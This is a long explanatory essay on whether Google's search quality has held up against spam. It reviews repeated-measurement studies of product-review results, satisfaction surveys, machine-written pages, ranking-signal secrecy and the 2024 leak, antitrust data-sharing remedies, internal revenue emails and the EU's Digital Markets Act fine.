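Google's announcements worked best for properties that it could check itself and that were worth having regardless of ranking. Low cost also helped, as the spread of free certificates showed. Under those conditions, Google loses little if every site owner optimizes, because even the minimum needed to pass is useful to visitors.

A biography could meet the first condition if Google checked the author's name against a medical register. Inventing a doctor would then fail, although a site could still pay a real one to sign articles without reading them. Without such a check, site owners mainly learn from the published criterion which claims to make.

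Sites can follow advice that was once sound but no longer serves a purpose. Helme found that 163,114 sites, about a fifth of those that responded in 2026, send browsers an instruction called X-XSS-Protection, which once turned on a defense against malicious code. Browsers have since removed the feature, but the number of sites sending it has almost quadrupled since 2015 and is still growing.

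## Repeated measurement of search results: has relevance held up?

Encryption and page speed are easy to measure, but they don't show whether the top results are good. To learn whether results have improved or declined, researchers have to repeat the same searches over a long period, and few have done so. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025), a technical report, found that past work consisted mainly of the search companies' studies of themselves and academic comparisons that typically used fewer than 100 queries.

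The claim that relevance has held up can mean three different things:

- Quality rose, so people get better results than they did at some earlier date.
- Quality held relative to the attack, so results are better than they would have been if spam had grown and nobody had corrected the ranking.
- The proxy stayed usable, so the ranking still helps enough for people to rely on it.

Even if spam tripled and results became slightly worse, Google's engineers might have prevented most of the damage, and people might still rely on the results.

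For the simplest searches, quality has clearly risen since 1997, when three of the four leading engines couldn't find their own sites when searched by name. In a German test with data from 2011, Google returned the correct result for 95.3 percent of 1,000 searches that each sought a particular site, according to *The enshittification of online search?* Engineers can easily check the results of such searches because each has one right answer, unlike a search for the best headphones.

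### A year of product review searches

In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tracked search results for product reviews. They built 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", from product categories in two public catalogs. For each query they collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They first collected results on 24 August 2022, then about every two weeks from 26 October 2022 to 19 September 2023. Google made eleven substantial ranking updates during the study.

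Many product reviews contain affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader follows them to a shop. A site can collect the commission without testing the products, so Bevendorff and colleagues used these links as a sign of how commercialized a page was. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks pages with the word-count formula BM25. ChatNoir searches a fixed crawl of 200 million popular web pages, in which they also counted affiliate links.

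| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Pages classified as reviews | Spam among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 54% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 3% |
| The whole crawl | 2.35% | 7% | Not measured |

The researchers sorted the most frequent sites by hand. Of the 45 in Google's results, they counted one as an authentic review site with real product tests. Another 14 were magazines or newspapers that reviewed products on the side, seven were review farms and four were outright spam. They found affiliate marketing in less than half of each engine's results, although they wrote in their abstract that the majority of search results use it.

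Affiliate links were 12 times as common in Google's results as in the crawl, but much of that gap comes from the queries. Someone who searches for "best headphones" wants a review, and few pages in the crawl are reviews. If we roughly assume that every page with affiliate links was a review, then 34 percent of the crawl's reviews had such links, compared with 46 percent of ChatNoir's, 54 percent of Google's and 71 percent of Bing's. Google's reviews would then be 1.6 times as likely as the crawl's to have affiliate links.

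Pages nearer the top also had more affiliate links on average. The correlation between rank and the average number of links was −0.99, which is nearly perfect. But it compares only 20 averages, one for each rank, and so leaves out the variation among individual pages. In most of the collections from Google, the average fell by about 0.2 links with each step down the ranking. If individual pages typically differed from these averages by 8 links, the correlation across individual pages would be only about −0.14. Bevendorff and colleagues point out that affiliate links alone can't predict a page's rank.

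Sites tend to put affiliate links in reviews, and reviews were also more common near the top, as they should be for these queries. The pattern therefore does not show that Google rewarded the links themselves.

### What happened after Google's updates

Bevendorff and colleagues considered three possible trends in spam over the year. It could rise, which would mean the search engines were losing, or fall, which would mean they were winning. It could also disappear from the results after an update and then return, as engineers and optimizers took turns adjusting. They judged the third most likely.

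To track the most heavily commercialized pages, the researchers measured the number of affiliate links that only one result in twenty exceeded. In Google's results, this number dropped sharply after the August and September 2022 updates, again after the February 2023 update, and slightly after the April update. Between updates, it rose slowly, reversing part of the decline. By the end, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start.

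The same measure kept rising for Bing until about January 2023, then fell by almost 70 percent between February and August. Microsoft publishes less about its updates, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it had acted against affiliate spam. Google's updates might instead have made some spam sites unprofitable, so they disappeared from Bing too.

Most outright spam sites were short-lived, and many had stopped working by the last collection. They commonly started with seemingly legitimate reviews and later switched to product lists copied from Amazon. Larger operations such as findthisbest.com and bestreviews.guide lasted longer, but they often vanished within two weeks of an update, at least for a while.

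The text of the results seemed to get worse in all three engines. The researchers divided the number of different words on a page by the total number of words, so a 1,000-word page with 400 different words would score 0.4. The scores fell steadily over the year, which suggests more repetitive writing. But this is a crude measure of quality because longer texts naturally repeat more words, so a thorough 3,000-word review will usually score lower than a superficial 300-word one.

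News coverage, such as 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*, turned these mixed findings into a simple story of decline. The study found a lot of spam, but that does not by itself mean that spam was increasing. Barry Schwartz, who covers search for the trade press, objected at the time that the study described an improvement at Google, according to Search Engine Roundtable. But the researchers had given reporters some grounds for the gloomier reading by writing that search engines "seem to lose the cat-and-mouse game that is SEO spam".

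### How far the study reaches

The improvement at Google depends heavily on the first collection, the only one the researchers made before the updates of August and September 2022. The next came two months later. If the results were unusually bad in August 2022, part of the improvement was a return to normal. The study also ended five days after an update in September 2023, too early to measure the update's full effect.

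In the last two collections, the number of affiliate links fell by about 0.07 with each place down the ranking, compared with 0.2 earlier. Google seemed to have started ranking some affiliate pages lower, but the study ended too soon to show whether this would last.

Affiliate links are also an imperfect sign of a bad review, since a site that tests the products it reviews can still get its income from such links. The software that identified reviews looked only for phrases such as "top picks" in a page's headings. The researchers checked 200 pages by hand and found that it had classified 79 percent of them correctly.

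Spammers have an unusually strong incentive to target product reviews, so the results are weak evidence about searches for asthma symptoms or a pharmacy's opening hours. Which engine does better can also depend on the subject. *The enshittification of online search?* tested 1,467 questions about the programming language Python in October 2023. The highest-ranked result from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, appeared at an average position of 1.9 on Bing and 2.8 on Google. If Stack Overflow gives the best answers, which is the report's assumption, Bing did better on these questions, although it had far more affiliate spam among its product reviews.

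### Google's own figures and an outside check

Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) makes a much stronger claim. The company said in March that its new core update and its work since 2022 would together reduce "low-quality, unoriginal content" in search results by 40 percent. In April it raised the figure to 45 percent.

Google attributed the forecast to "our evaluations" and did not publish the queries, the definition of low quality or the starting level. A 45 percent reduction could mean that low-quality content fell from 20 percent of results to 11 percent, or from 2 percent to 1.1 percent. The evaluation may also have used the update's assumptions about what makes a page unhelpful, in which case it would have missed the same bad pages as the update.

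For an independent study covering the same period, *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) sent 1.4 million queries to Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. They scored the reliability of the sites in the results using ratings from earlier research, where the conspiracy site Infowars gets 0.05. The average score rose only from 0.782 to 0.792, although Google completed three core updates and two spam updates between the first and last collections.

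This doesn't refute Google's figure. The scores apply to whole sites, so removing thousands of copied recipes might hardly change the average. The queries also came from social media posts urging people to search for something, such as "vaccines cause autism", and aren't typical of what people look up. Still, the study shows that an outside researcher could examine more than a million results pages from before and after the update without seeing a large improvement.

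Google used to show a warning above some search results when they might not be reliable. Robertson and colleagues also found that by September 2024 the warning had disappeared from all 1.4 million results pages, yet many of the queries that had once triggered it still led to unreliable sites. Anyone tracking quality by counting the warnings would have wrongly concluded that Google had solved the problem.

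### What satisfaction surveys measure

The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), a survey of US consumers, has the longest public series on satisfaction with Google. Google's score peaked at 86 out of 100 in 2008 and 2009 and fell to a low of 75 in 2022, according to Search Engine Land's *Survey* (2024). It recovered to 80 in 2023 and 81 in 2024, the latest year available.

Satisfaction therefore recovered from its low but did not return to its peak. The first big drop came in 2010, when the score for search engines and portals fell 7 percent to 77, mostly because of Google (Quality Digest, *ACSI Study*, 2010). Content farms may have contributed, since they were spreading at the time and Google had not yet released Panda, but nothing in the survey connects them to the drop.

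Satisfaction scores also move with consumers' general mood. The national average across all industries rose from 76.7 in the second quarter of 2023 to 77.9 a year later (Fornell, 2026), so Google's one-point gain over roughly the same period may have had little to do with search. The more detailed ratings in ACSI's *Search Engines and Information* cover matters such as the mobile app, loading speed, freshness of content and the number of ads, but none covers the accuracy of results. Someone who buys a bad vacuum cleaner because of a fake review may still be satisfied with the search that led to it.

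Surveys are better evidence that the proxy stayed usable. In a survey of 1,014 US adults described in *65% of US adults have turned to Reddit or TikTok* (Rijo, 2026), about two thirds had at some point turned to those sites when Google didn't help, but 88 percent had used Google to choose the business they most recently picked. Newer alternatives have not convinced people either. ACSI's *Press Release AI Platforms Study 2026* (2026) gave AI platforms such as ChatGPT and Gemini a score of 73. *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* (Jarboe, 2026) reports a YouGov survey in which 28 percent of Americans trusted AI search, about 40 percentage points fewer than trusted search engines.

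Usability is a low standard, however. People may keep using Google out of habit, because it is the default on their phone, or because the alternatives are worse. The antitrust court found that Google's own research had shown the company could significantly reduce quality without losing search revenue. Continued use therefore doesn't show that results have stayed as relevant.

### Machine-written pages in search results

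Bevendorff and colleagues stopped collecting results in September 2023, before most of the growth in machine-written text. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) provides more recent evidence. Between February and August 2025, the researchers searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 wikiHow articles. They chose Bing because its interface for software returned the same results as its website, while Google's didn't. They then ran a detector of machine-written text on 15 pages from each of the 18,169 sites that had enough English prose.

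Of these sites, 13.6 percent consisted mostly of machine-written text. For 43.8 percent of the queries, at least one of the top ten results came from such a site. Bing ranked them only slightly lower, at a median position of 12 compared with 11 for other sites.

These figures are minimums, because the method misses text from newer models and wrongly flagged only about 0.12 percent of human-written sites in tests. It flagged none of the 67 sites that the researchers made with a commercial website builder in September 2026.

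A machine-written guide can still be correct and useful, and the researchers did not rate the content. But some of it was plainly made to collect visits. One group of 18 sites, all paid through the same advertising account, had published more than 290,000 posts on narrow subjects such as eggs. Each site attributed every article to a single invented author, with a generated portrait and a generic biography.

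Bing's 13.6 percent is hard to judge because its results mix old and new sites in unknown proportions. Neither all sites nor new sites alone are a fair comparison. Machine-written text dominated 7.3 percent of all the sites in the researchers' sample of the web from 2020 to 2026, and by that measure Bing seems to have favored such sites. But it dominated 25 percent of the sites that first appeared in the sample in the first half of 2025, and by that measure Bing may have filtered out almost half of them.

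### The missing counterfactual

To show that quality held up relative to the attack, researchers would need to know what the results would look like if Google had stopped correcting its ranking. Google could get part of the answer by running its 2022 ranking system on the web of 2026. This test would understate what correction has achieved, because spammers now target the current system. If Google had kept the old one, they would have spent four years learning to exploit it.

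ChatNoir ranks pages by their words alone, yet it returned less affiliate spam than Google. Nobody earns money by ranking first on ChatNoir, so nobody writes pages to exploit it, and its fixed crawl can't fill up with new spam. If Google adopted the same formula, site owners would soon go back to keyword stuffing, as they did in the 1990s.

The web has also changed too much for a simple comparison between years. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that 24 percent of pages that automated programs can collect contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Since early 2025 the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year, compared with 4.6 points in the two years before. Estimates of the change depend on the method. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is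 Written With AI?*, reported 10 percent for English pages in July 2026. They counted the pages that a detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues used the same detector but corrected for its mistakes.

AI text was least common on the sites with the largest number of important incoming links, at 11.6 percent, and most common on those with the fewest, at 27.5 percent. An engine that favors well-linked sites would therefore show a smaller share of AI text than the web as a whole, even if its engineers had done nothing new.

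The results page has also changed. Google's AI-written summaries appeared for 51.5 percent of a sample of real users' queries in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026). Searchers who read only the summary depend on its accuracy and are less affected by the quality of the pages ranked below it. About half of US adults now use chatbots. If they take their harder questions there, Google will receive easier ones, and its average result may look better even if the ranking hasn't improved.

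Regulation can also change the quality of search results. Google said in September 2026 that changes required by the European Union had caused the largest drop in quality in its search engine's history (Schwartz, 2026, *Google says DMA changes in EU resulted in worse degradation*). Google has an interest in saying so. But if Google is right, European results got worse for a reason unrelated to spam, and researchers who compared only the start and end of the year could easily blame spammers.

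A fixed test, with the same queries judged by the same standard every year, might avoid these problems, but its judgments would soon be out of date. Robertson and colleagues found that only about a third of the pages returned for a query still appeared five months later, so most of the results would need new judgments each time. The queries would age too. Few people still search for the best fax machine, for example. Fresh queries would solve that problem, but a lower score could then simply mean that the new queries were harder.

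Goodhart's law would also apply to a fixed standard. If Google rewarded pages for using a wide range of words, a site owner could ask a language model to replace every repeated word with a synonym. The measured quality of the text would rise while readers found it harder to follow. Keeping the standard secret would delay this, but other researchers could not check the results. Google's own internal standard has also changed. Once Google added experience to its instructions for raters, an unchanged page could get a different rating.

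Search quality has recently become harder to measure from outside Google. In *Google Plays Dumb*, the rank-tracking company Nozzle examined 248 million results pages and found that Google had often given Nozzle's software results for only part of a query. In response to "easy strawberry jam", for example, Google returned pages about a television series called *Easy*. From 16 September to 21 October 2026, this happened on 13.9 percent of the pages Nozzle checked, and on 39.9 percent on the worst day. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade press reports of another fault, in which Google replaced the usual sites with social media and forums on 5 to 20 percent of some trackers' pages. Researchers who repeated the product review study that autumn could have mistaken Google's treatment of their software for a collapse in search quality.

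## Court exhibits and a leak: how much secrecy protects ranking signals

Google also limits what outsiders can learn about how it produces its results, because it expects spammers to exploit whatever they learn. If Google's defenses depend on this secrecy, a leak could undo years of repairs. The antitrust case and a 2024 leak of internal documents offer some evidence of how much protection the secrecy provides.

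### Google's case for obscurity

In January 2026 Google asked the trial court to suspend part of its order in the antitrust case. The order requires Google to give rivals data about its index, including a spam score for every page. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, argued in an affidavit that fighting spam "depends on obscurity" and that a spam signal loses its value once outsiders know about it. She considered it realistic that a rival could suffer a leak or a break-in, because the data is so valuable. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes the affidavit at length.

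Spammers already buy or hack legitimate sites and replace the content with spam. Reid warned that a list of spam scores would show them which sites to target. The list would probably help most with finding sites that are cheap to buy or easy to hack. Anyone can already see that Google trusts a newspaper that ranks first for popular queries, but the list could reveal that a gardening club's neglected site has an equally good score. Its owner might sell it for very little or protect it with a weak password.

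Public Knowledge (2026), a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, opposed the suspension. It argued in its brief that Google keeps revising spam scores as spammers and its own methods change, so a single disclosure gives spammers no permanent guide. This is a good answer to the worry that spammers could learn how the detector works, but a weaker one to Reid's example, because the gardening club's score may stay the same for years and a spammer needs it to be right only on the day of the purchase. After that, Google's defense depends on how soon it notices the new content and rescores the site.

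### Why a ranking signal is unlike a secret key

Security engineers generally distrust systems that are safe only while nobody knows how they work. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Modern encryption follows this principle. The method is public, and the key is a random number that the user can replace if it leaks. With a good cipher, an almost correct guess at the key reveals no more than a completely wrong one.

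To replace a compromised ranking signal, engineers have to find another measurement that good pages score well on and bad pages don't. They can't use something random, because a signal is useful only if it tracks quality.

Using a signal also reveals information about it. A site owner who adds links and rises from eighth place to sixth has learned that links probably help, even without knowing their weight. A thief facing a lock with ten dials, each numbered 0 to 9, may have to try 10 billion combinations if the lock reacts only when every digit is right. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, 100 tries are enough. Search results are much noisier than clicking dials, but Google's signals are monotonic, so an owner who finds the right direction can usually keep going.

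Kerckhoffs's principle is still a useful reason to ask how well a signal works once everyone knows about it. Some signals remain useful, such as PageRank, which has been public since 1998. The US District Court for the District of Columbia noted that it is now "widely known", yet Google still uses a version of it. Site owners know the exact thresholds for page speed, but they still have to make their pages faster to meet them. A filter that looks for a phrase one spam program leaves in every article is much more fragile, because the spammer can delete the phrase in seconds. Secrecy therefore matters most for signals that are easy to fake or evade.

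### How optimizers infer signals

Search optimization is a $74 billion industry, according to Gandhi, who wrote about the 2024 leak for the competition policy site ProMarket. Its practitioners have several ways to work out what Google rewards.

In a correlation study, an analyst collects the top results for thousands of queries and checks which properties, such as length or number of links, vary with rank. Good pages often have many of these properties at once, so a property can correlate with rank even if Google never measures it. For example, Bevendorff and colleagues found that product pages near the top of the results had more affiliate links, but this didn't show that Google rewards the links.

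Controlled tests can separate the causes. An optimizer might publish two nearly identical pages about an invented word, so that no other page competes, and put the word in the title of only one. If the title had no effect, that page would come first half the time, and the chance of it coming first in all ten of ten such tests, each with a new word, would be about 1 in 1,000. An effect found this way may still not apply to ordinary queries, where links and clicks can outweigh the title.

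Optimizers also study patents and statements by Google's staff. Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim, for example, has many patents related to Navboost, the company's record of users' clicks. A patent shows that engineers developed an idea but not that Google uses it. Staff also have a reason to play down signals that are easy to fake.

After a ranking update, optimizers compare the sites that gained visitors with those that lost them. This comparison can be misleading when Google changes several things at once.

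Court documents have become another source of information about ranking signals. The day after the court's remedies opinion in September 2025, the SEO consultant Marie Haynes suggested that a poor spam score might explain why Google wasn't crawling a site, according to Search Engine Roundtable. The court had found that spam, quality and popularity signals help determine how often Google crawls a page, which supports her suggestion.

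An optimizer can also succeed without identifying any signal. Students in Raifer and colleagues' ranking contest did so by copying the winners. Secrecy does little to prevent this, because anyone can read the top-ranked pages.

### The 2024 leak

In May 2024 two SEO analysts, Rand Fishkin and Mike King, published separate analyses of leaked Google documentation. The documentation covered more than 2,500 modules and 14,000 attributes, pieces of information that Google stores and may use in ranking. It did not include the weights or formulas. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but said that some might be outdated or incomplete.

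Some attributes seemed to contradict what Google had told site owners. The company had denied that click rates were important in ranking, that it used Chrome browser data to rank sites, and that new sites had to wait before they could rank well. Court exhibits have since supported the analysts on the first two points. Navboost relies on clicks, and Kim described a popularity signal that uses Chrome data, according to call notes that the US Department of Justice published. The third point is less certain because it rests on an attribute called "hostAge", and Google might record a site's age for another purpose, such as spotting old domains that have changed hands.

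Because of Google's secrecy, site owners who believed its statements knew less about the role of clicks in ranking than optimizers who ignored those statements and ran their own tests.

Some of the leaked names are more useful to a spammer than others. A spammer who learns that clicks matter can buy false clicks, and one who suspects that age matters can buy an old domain. But the documents also mentioned flags for official sources on Covid and elections, and knowing about these is little help to a spammer who can't get a site onto the list of official sources or break into one already on it.

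Kim said that the leaked documents did not give the curves and thresholds, which determine how much credit a page gets for each value of a signal. Engineers often use an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Suppose a page with x links gets this much credit:

credit = 1/(1 + e^(−(x − 50)/10))

Going from 30 links to 70 raises the credit from 0.12 to 0.88, but another 40 links add only 0.12. A spammer who knows the curve can stop at 70, while one who knows only that links count may buy too few to matter or so many that they trigger a spam filter. Keeping the curve secret therefore makes spam more expensive, even though the spammer already knows that more links help.

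If the names alone had been enough to defeat Google's defenses, the quality of results should have dropped after May 2024. Robertson and colleagues collected results before and after the leak and found that the average reliability of the sites rose slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse, but they didn't measure spam, and Google's updates over the same period could have hidden the leak's effect. Their data also can't test Reid's warning about spam scores, because the leaked documentation described kinds of data, not the scores of individual sites.

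### What queries and clicks would give away

Kim thought the leaked documents were too vague for anyone to reconstruct Google's signals, but added that "the data likely does" contain enough detail. He said that if Google had to hand over queries, web addresses and clicks, rivals could easily work out the main components of its score. Its page quality score would be especially easy to copy, because it depends mostly on the site and changes little from one query to the next.

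A simplified example shows why. Suppose a rival wants to sort 100 sites by Google's quality score and can find queries that they all answer equally well, so that only quality determines their order. Ten results can appear in about 3.6 million different orders, so each list carries enough information that, in principle, as few as 25 lists could be enough to sort all 100 sites. Real pages also differ in relevance, so the rival would need many more lists, and far more still to cover millions of sites.

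Google's Pandu Nayak made a similar claim in his own call, according to notes that the US Department of Justice also published. He said that even hundreds of pairs of queries and results would be enough to approximate certain signals, and that a rival could use these approximations to train a model. The rival could do this through distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the output of another, without knowing the original signals.

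Nayak pointed to RankEmbed, a Google model that turns queries and pages into lists of numbers and compares them. Google trained it on a sample of one month's searches. It works well for common queries but can do poorly on rare ones.

These claims helped Google's case against sharing its data, and neither set of notes includes an estimate of how accurate a copy would be. The court cited one estimate that Google's data on rare queries would raise the share of Bing's desktop users who click on a result from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, which suggests a modest benefit, at least for an established rival. But Bing was already about as good as Google on desktop computers, and the court thought it might gain more on phones.

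If Nayak is right, secrecy is already failing to protect some of Google's signals, with or without a court order. Search results are public, and a spammer could collect a few hundred results pages by hand. An approximate copy of the ranker, built from such pages, would let the spammer test changes without alerting Google. Bigdeli and colleagues' experiments suggest that this testing can help, since their attack also worked on rankers it had not been trained on. But the copy would lack Google's click records and might not reproduce its spam detection.

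### What Google has to share

After finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered it to share some of its data with "qualified competitors", which can include AI companies as well as search engines. The court's *Final Judgment* (2025) sets out what they receive. The table compares this with some of the data the court refused to include.

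| Data | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses, duplicates, crawl dates and device type for each indexed page | Share once | Helps rivals build an index faster |
| Spam score for each page | Share once | Helps rivals avoid crawling worthless pages |
| User data behind RankEmbed and Glue, a model built on 13 months of search logs | Share at least twice, with privacy protection | Reduces an advantage Google gained from its unlawful contracts |
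| Quality scores | Withhold | Most of the inputs are not user data |
| Popularity scores | Withhold | Too little evidence about their inputs |
| Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things | Withhold | Does not come directly from user data |

Google also doesn't have to share its algorithms or ranking signals as part of the user data. It doesn't have to hand over the pages it has crawled either, so rivals still have to crawl the web themselves.

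The court chose which data Google had to share mainly by asking what Google had gained from its unlawful contracts, so its choices don't closely follow the risk of spam. It excluded popularity scores because the plaintiffs hadn't shown how much those scores depended on user data. It conceded that the record had a similar gap for spam scores, yet ordered Google to share them. The court did not decide whether rivals could have used the quality and popularity scores to reverse engineer Google's ranking, because it had excluded both for other reasons.

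Google gave Yahoo Japan comparable index data under a 2010 agreement. This suggests that Google could accept the risk of sharing it with a partner it had chosen, although several rivals are harder to supervise than one partner.

Google must also supply rivals with search results for up to 40 percent of their US queries in the first year, and the limit falls over five years. The queries must come from human users, which makes it harder for a rival to reconstruct Google's signals by sending thousands of artificial queries that differ in only one respect.

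The competitors must meet security standards, accept regular audits and requalify every year. They may not sell or share the data without permission. In its opinion on the final judgment, the US District Court for the District of Columbia said it wanted the yearly requalification because an audit might discover misuse only after the damage was done.

These rules should deter a company from passing the data to spammers, but they can't rule out theft. Suppose six competitors each have a 2 percent chance of a serious leak every year. Over the six years of the judgment, the chance of at least one leak would be about 52 percent. The usefulness of the leaked data would depend heavily on its age. Spam scores that leaked in the sixth year might be too old to provide much information about active spam sites, but could still help spammers identify some neglected sites with good reputations.

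### The appeals

Google appealed on 16 January 2026 and asked the trial court to suspend the requirements to share data and supply search results during the appeal. It wants the monopoly finding itself reversed. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's argument that "competition on the merits" never breaks antitrust law. If Google wins on that point, the data-sharing order will lose its legal basis.

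The government has appealed because it considers the remedies too weak. It wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but overturn the decision letting Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and other partners, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).

The two sides have also kept arguing in the trial court over how to carry out the order. Google complained that the government's proposed measures went beyond what the court had intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. But both sides want a quick decision on the appeals, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they jointly asked for oral argument as early as 9 December 2026.

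## Court and regulatory findings on the search engine's own incentives

The antitrust case also produced evidence about how much Google gains from good results. Engineers can repair a ranking signal only if their employer will pay for the work. Google's search income comes from advertisers, not searchers, so what is best for the company may not be best for searchers.

### The founders' warning

Before Google sold any ads, its founders, Brin and Page, predicted in an appendix to their 1998 paper that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

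Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They thought an engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They had also noticed that a major engine didn't return a large airline's home page when someone searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive ad linked to searches for its name, and it wouldn't have needed the ad on a better engine. Berman and Katona's model of SEO contains the same conflict between better unpaid results and advertising revenue.

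Brin and Page expected users to punish blatant bias. OpenText reportedly sold the top places in its search results, which caused an uproar, and it soon ceased to be viable. But Brin and Page thought the market would tolerate subtler bias, such as ranking friendly companies slightly higher and competitors slightly lower, because it is so hard to detect. They wanted academics to run a competitive search engine whose workings were public.

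Brin and Page also thought the conflict between ad revenue and search quality was limited, because some advertisers have something new to offer or want customers to switch products, and would pay for ads even on an excellent search engine. But they gave only a few examples and did not measure how much an engine could earn or lose by letting its results get worse.

### What worse results would cost Google

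In 2020, Google tested for about three months the effect of weakening some of its largest ranking components, including Navboost, its record of users' clicks. The test lowered the raters' Information Satisfaction score by one point, about twice the loss that Pandu Nayak expected from removing Wikipedia. Global search revenue fell by between 0.66 and 0.99 percent, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia.

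In its August 2024 opinion, the court compared Google's freedom to lower search quality to the power to raise prices, a standard sign of monopoly. Google had also admitted that when it changes its search engine, it doesn't consider whether users will switch to particular rivals. The court still called this direct evidence limited and relied mainly on Google's 89 percent share of US searches and the barriers facing new competitors.

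Google's advertising revenue was more than $146 billion in 2021, so a one-point decline in quality would have cost it about $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion a year, or less than 1 percent of that revenue. In the same year, Google paid more than $26 billion to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. That was nearly four times all its other search-specific costs combined, which implies that those other costs were about $7 billion. Google would therefore have profited from accepting the decline only if doing so saved at least 15 to 20 percent of those other costs.

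The study also probably missed some of the long-term loss. Someone whose phone came with Google as the default might put up with poor results for three months but switch after three years. Nayak testified that much larger declines in quality might drive away far more users than the study suggested. Worse unpaid results may also have led some people to click on ads, which would have hidden part of the loss from people who searched less.

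The test weakened the ranking in general and did not specifically let in more spam. Searchers might react more strongly to a fake shop than to a page that is slightly off topic.

### Pressure from the advertising side in 2019

On 5 February 2019, the year before the study, two Google executives declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because search revenue was falling behind forecast. In their email, *Search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), they blamed slow growth in the number of queries, delays in launching changes that would raise revenue, and weak demand from some advertisers. They asked the search and Chrome browser teams to help find out what had happened to queries. They also wrote that they prided themselves on not asking their teams to worry about revenue, and told recipients to keep the message to a small group.

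The next day Ben Gomes, then the head of search, wrote, "We are getting too close to the money," in *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2019), an email exchange with two colleagues. He was willing to have his team investigate the lost queries but not help make up the lost revenue.

The three had been discussing a proposed company goal of increasing commercial queries by 2 percent that year. Shashi Thakur pointed out that better search can reduce the number of queries, because people find what they want sooner. He compared Google to a mall that wants shoppers to come back often but finish each visit quickly. Nick Fox wrote that the search team aimed for neither revenue nor queries, and he thought this had served Google well. He noted that the advertising team's methods had produced strong revenue growth but also two and a half screens of ads on phones.

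The number of queries is also a proxy for how useful a search engine is, and it can fail as link counts do. Someone looking for a pharmacy's opening hours adds one query to the count if the first search finds them, but three if it returns spam and they have to search twice more.

Gomes made a similar point in a draft reply to Prabhakar Raghavan, then the head of advertising, writing that Google could easily increase queries in the short term by turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements. He later testified that he never sent the draft and that Google would never have done those things, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023). Gomes and Raghavan agreed to replace the query count with a measure based on groups of queries. Gomes left his post about a year later, and Raghavan eventually ran both search and advertising.

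The draft also contains the most direct evidence that pursuing growth took effort away from quality. Gomes complained that most of the search team's staff positions had gone to growth projects and worried that Google was investing too little in research. The code yellow had taken up search and Chrome engineers' time for seven weeks.

The pressure continued in May, when the advertising executive Jerry Dischler asked in *Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2019) whether Google should undo a change to Chrome's address bar that had reduced the number of queries. Anil Sabharwal, who led the Chrome team, had written that everyone agreed undoing it would be worse for users. Dischler also asked about quick "ranking tweaks". The ranking experiments under discussion concerned the suggestions that appear as someone types in Chrome's address bar, rather than search results.

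Google responded to the emails by saying neither its advertising systems nor the ads it shows for a query affect the unpaid results. Where's Your Ed At's *In Response To Google*, a critic's reply to a later version of this statement, objected that the advertising and finance divisions still influenced the search team.

Both claims can be true. The emails show executives pressing the search team for growth, but they don't show anyone changing the ranking of web pages to sell ads or leaving spam in place because it was profitable. Advertising can still make search worse without affecting the ranking formula, by taking up engineers' time or pushing the unpaid results further down the screen.

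### Google's own services on the results page

Google can also favor itself through the layout of the page. The European Union's Digital Markets Act forbids certain large platforms from ranking their own services more favorably than similar services from other companies. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule in search. It found that Google displayed its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominently than its rivals' results, for example by placing its own at the top of the page or adding pictures and filters to them. The Commission's announcement, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), also covers a separate €430 million fine over Google's app store.

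The search decision covers nine services, including a translation tool and a solitaire game that Google programmed itself, according to PPC Land. Google's parent company, Alphabet, argued that a search engine may answer in any format, so these features were part of the search engine rather than separate services. The Commission accepted that results can take any format, but it classified each feature by what people could do with it. A box that lets them filter and compare hotel offers, for example, does more than help them find websites.

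Google had 60 days to comply or risk further penalties. In *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act*, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, replied that the company was having to remove useful features, such as instant hotel prices, and called the result "product degradation". Google said it was considering an appeal, according to Tech Policy Press' *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine*. It has appealed a separate EU order to share search data, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

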